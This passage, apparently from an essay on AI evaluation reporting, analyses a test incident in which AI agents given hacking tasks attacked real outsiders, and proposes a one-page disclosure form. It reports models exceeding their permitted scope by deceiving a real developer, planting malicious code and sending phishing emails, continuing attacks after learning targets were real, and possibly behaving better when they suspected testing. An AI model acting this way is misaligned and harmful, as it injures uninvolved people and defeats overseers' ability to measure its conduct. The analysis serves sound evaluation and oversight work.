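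Anthropic's newer models also did better in the company's own replays, where they began the attack between 0 and 13 percent of the time. Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed, while the institute can't rule out that the models just recognize tests more often. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2 percent of runs that somebody might be testing its behavior, and the newer Anthropic models wrote this much more often. After reading Opus 5.5's transcripts, the researchers thought its suspicions might partly explain its good record.

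For recognizing the test to explain the whole drop from 60 to 0.3 percent, it would have to stop the behavior in all but about one in 200 of the runs where Mythos 5 would have attacked. That seems unlikely but is possible, since a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. The reasons in the last column offer some support for the training explanation, though a model that suspected its conduct was being tested might write the same reasons. Anthropic's replays are also less useful for this comparison because the newer models had to continue from a transcript that Mythos 5 had written.

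Suspicion can also make a model behave worse if it thinks that nothing it reaches is real. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its 32 percent figure might therefore be higher than it would be on the real internet, although its targets were outside the permitted scope whether or not they were real.

The claim that newer models attacked less holds only for Anthropic's models. Among OpenAI's, the attack rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent and then 32 percent.

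### What the institute, the companies and the headlines said

The institute asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance". It acknowledged that its own design choices had partly enabled the behavior, and that a few events under very specific conditions couldn't show how likely the behavior was elsewhere. It also insisted that the behavior was "possible, sustained, and new". These statements are consistent, but it is easy to quote only the caveats or only the claim.

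The companies' first statements concentrated on the test. OpenAI began with the custom configurations and lowered safeguards, then gave a fairly full account of what its model had done and why the institute considered it out of bounds. Anthropic told reporters in August that the incident showed "the need for a broader conversation" about evaluating capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A reader who saw only that quotation might have thought that the problem lay entirely in how people test models. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed the unauthorized actions, the missing safeguards and the deliberate internet access together. By October, after studying the transcripts, the company called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

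Axios' headline was one of the more careful ones in August because it included the words "during testing". Moon (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, also said that this was a test, but "spree" suggests a string of separate attacks. eSecurity Planet's headline, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, gave the largest number but no denominator, although the article gave the figure of 10 in 122 runs. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) shows that a headline can include a denominator.

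The Record reported that an AI agent had created fake personas, planted malicious code and sent phishing emails "all without human instruction". The institute had told the agent to hack into a network, but nobody had told it to do those things to real developers. The phrase is therefore defensible, but readers who don't know about the instruction to hack may think the agent started hacking on its own.

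The October headlines made a less obvious mistake by mixing the replays with the incident. The model attacked real people in July, but it was unclear what it understood at the time. The evidence that it would carry on after learning that its target was real comes from simulations. Tech Times UK's headline *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) combines the two, as if testers had warned the model about real victims during the attack. In Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026), "ignored" similarly implies that the model knew about the harm, and the headline also implies that harm occurred. The software developer Willison avoided this mistake in August by quoting the technical report's sentence on how uncertain it was that the model recognized its targets as real.

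### A one-page disclosure form

The reporting rules from wargames and penetration testing fit on a one-page form. The table shows this form and how the institute scores on it, based on the August post and the October report by Järviniemi and colleagues.

| Item | What evaluators should write | The institute's score |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Verdict, search for faults, capability or propensity, and any later change of use | Met. Capability in August, propensity in October |
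| Threat model | The attacker, with its means and aims | Partly met. The August post mentions a capable human attacker, but says little about what the model would have in ordinary use |
| Advantages | Everything the attackers had at the start or received later, and which findings it affects | Met. Both main conditions are near the top of the August post, which also discusses the missing instruction |
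| Handicaps | Limits on time, budget and methods, and any sign that the model recognized the test | Partly met. The August post explains the faulty task but gives no budget; the October report covers budgets and recognition |
| Denominators | Runs for each model and condition, and the rule for counting | Partly met. The August post doesn't say how many runs had the faulty instructions |
| Failed attacks | What the attackers tried and what stopped them | Met. The August post credits human reviewers, including a member of the public |
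| Skill needed | The least capable attacker who could have done the same | Not met |
| Summary sentence | The main finding with its condition inside it | Partly met. The August post's opening sentence omits the internet access and missing filters |

This is a respectable result for an organization reporting on its own mistake, but the missing item would have been useful. Readers learn that the worst attempt came close enough to worry the institute, but not whether a mediocre human hacker could have made the same attempt in an afternoon. For a finding about propensity, the equivalent question is how little it takes to trigger the behavior, and readers can partly answer it from the October replays.

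The last item does the most to prevent misreporting. The opening of UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) also omits the internet access and the lack of safety filters. The title of the institute's September post on GPT-6 Astra is better because it ends with "in simulations". For the July incident, the sentence could read: "In a hacking test with open internet access and safety filters off, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 9 of 43 runs, at worst by deceiving a real developer, which nobody had asked it to do."

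AI standards already require parts of the form. Testers who follow STREAM, a voluntary 2025 standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability, report the threat model, the version of the model, the state of its safeguards, the methods they used to bring out its abilities, and the number of runs with a measure of uncertainty. That covers most of the form's first five items, though for a different kind of danger. Developers who sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to describe their risk scenarios, evaluations and results to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish only a summary, and only as far as the public needs it to assess or reduce the risk.

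Neither document includes anything like the leg-up log that European banks' testers keep, and neither requires the main sentence of a report to state the condition under which it holds. The EU code also applies to developers, not government testers, so it placed no duty on the institute.

### Objections to the form

Disclosure could help attackers, including later AI models that learn from published reports during training. A detailed account of how a monitor failed could show them what to try, and published scenarios are easier to recognize as tests. The October report had to weigh these risks against the benefits of openness. It removes names and technical details from the transcripts it quotes but includes the full edited summary from the replays, so outsiders can judge whether the 16 statements were as clear as the researchers say.

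The form requires much less than that and, like the banks' test summaries, can leave out how an attack worked. Failed attacks are the hardest item to publish safely, because readers can use a list of what a monitor caught to guess what it might miss. Evaluators may therefore have to describe failed attacks by type.

The other objection is that a developer could use a long list of conditions to explain away any result. In the July incident, a developer could have cited the internet access, the missing filters and the faulty task. The form guards against this by requiring evaluators to say which finding each condition affects, so nobody can use the internet access to explain away the deception. A developer who claims that a condition explains the behavior should also be willing to repeat the test without it, as both organizations did for the model's apparent belief that its targets were simulated.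 That belief turned out not to explain the behavior well, at least once an attack was under way.

Both objections weaken if an independent reviewer sees everything and the public gets the form. During the October investigation, a few researchers at the institute and at Anthropic could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. The institute was also giving the transcripts to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. A reviewer with that access can check whether the public form left out an embarrassing condition or exaggerated a convenient one.

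"Independent review" can mean much less than this, so reviewers need to disclose their own conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) do so at the top of their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. The company redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they didn't change any conclusions. That is good evidence about this review, but a veto also affects what readers can infer from reviews in general, because they will never see the ones a developer blocked.
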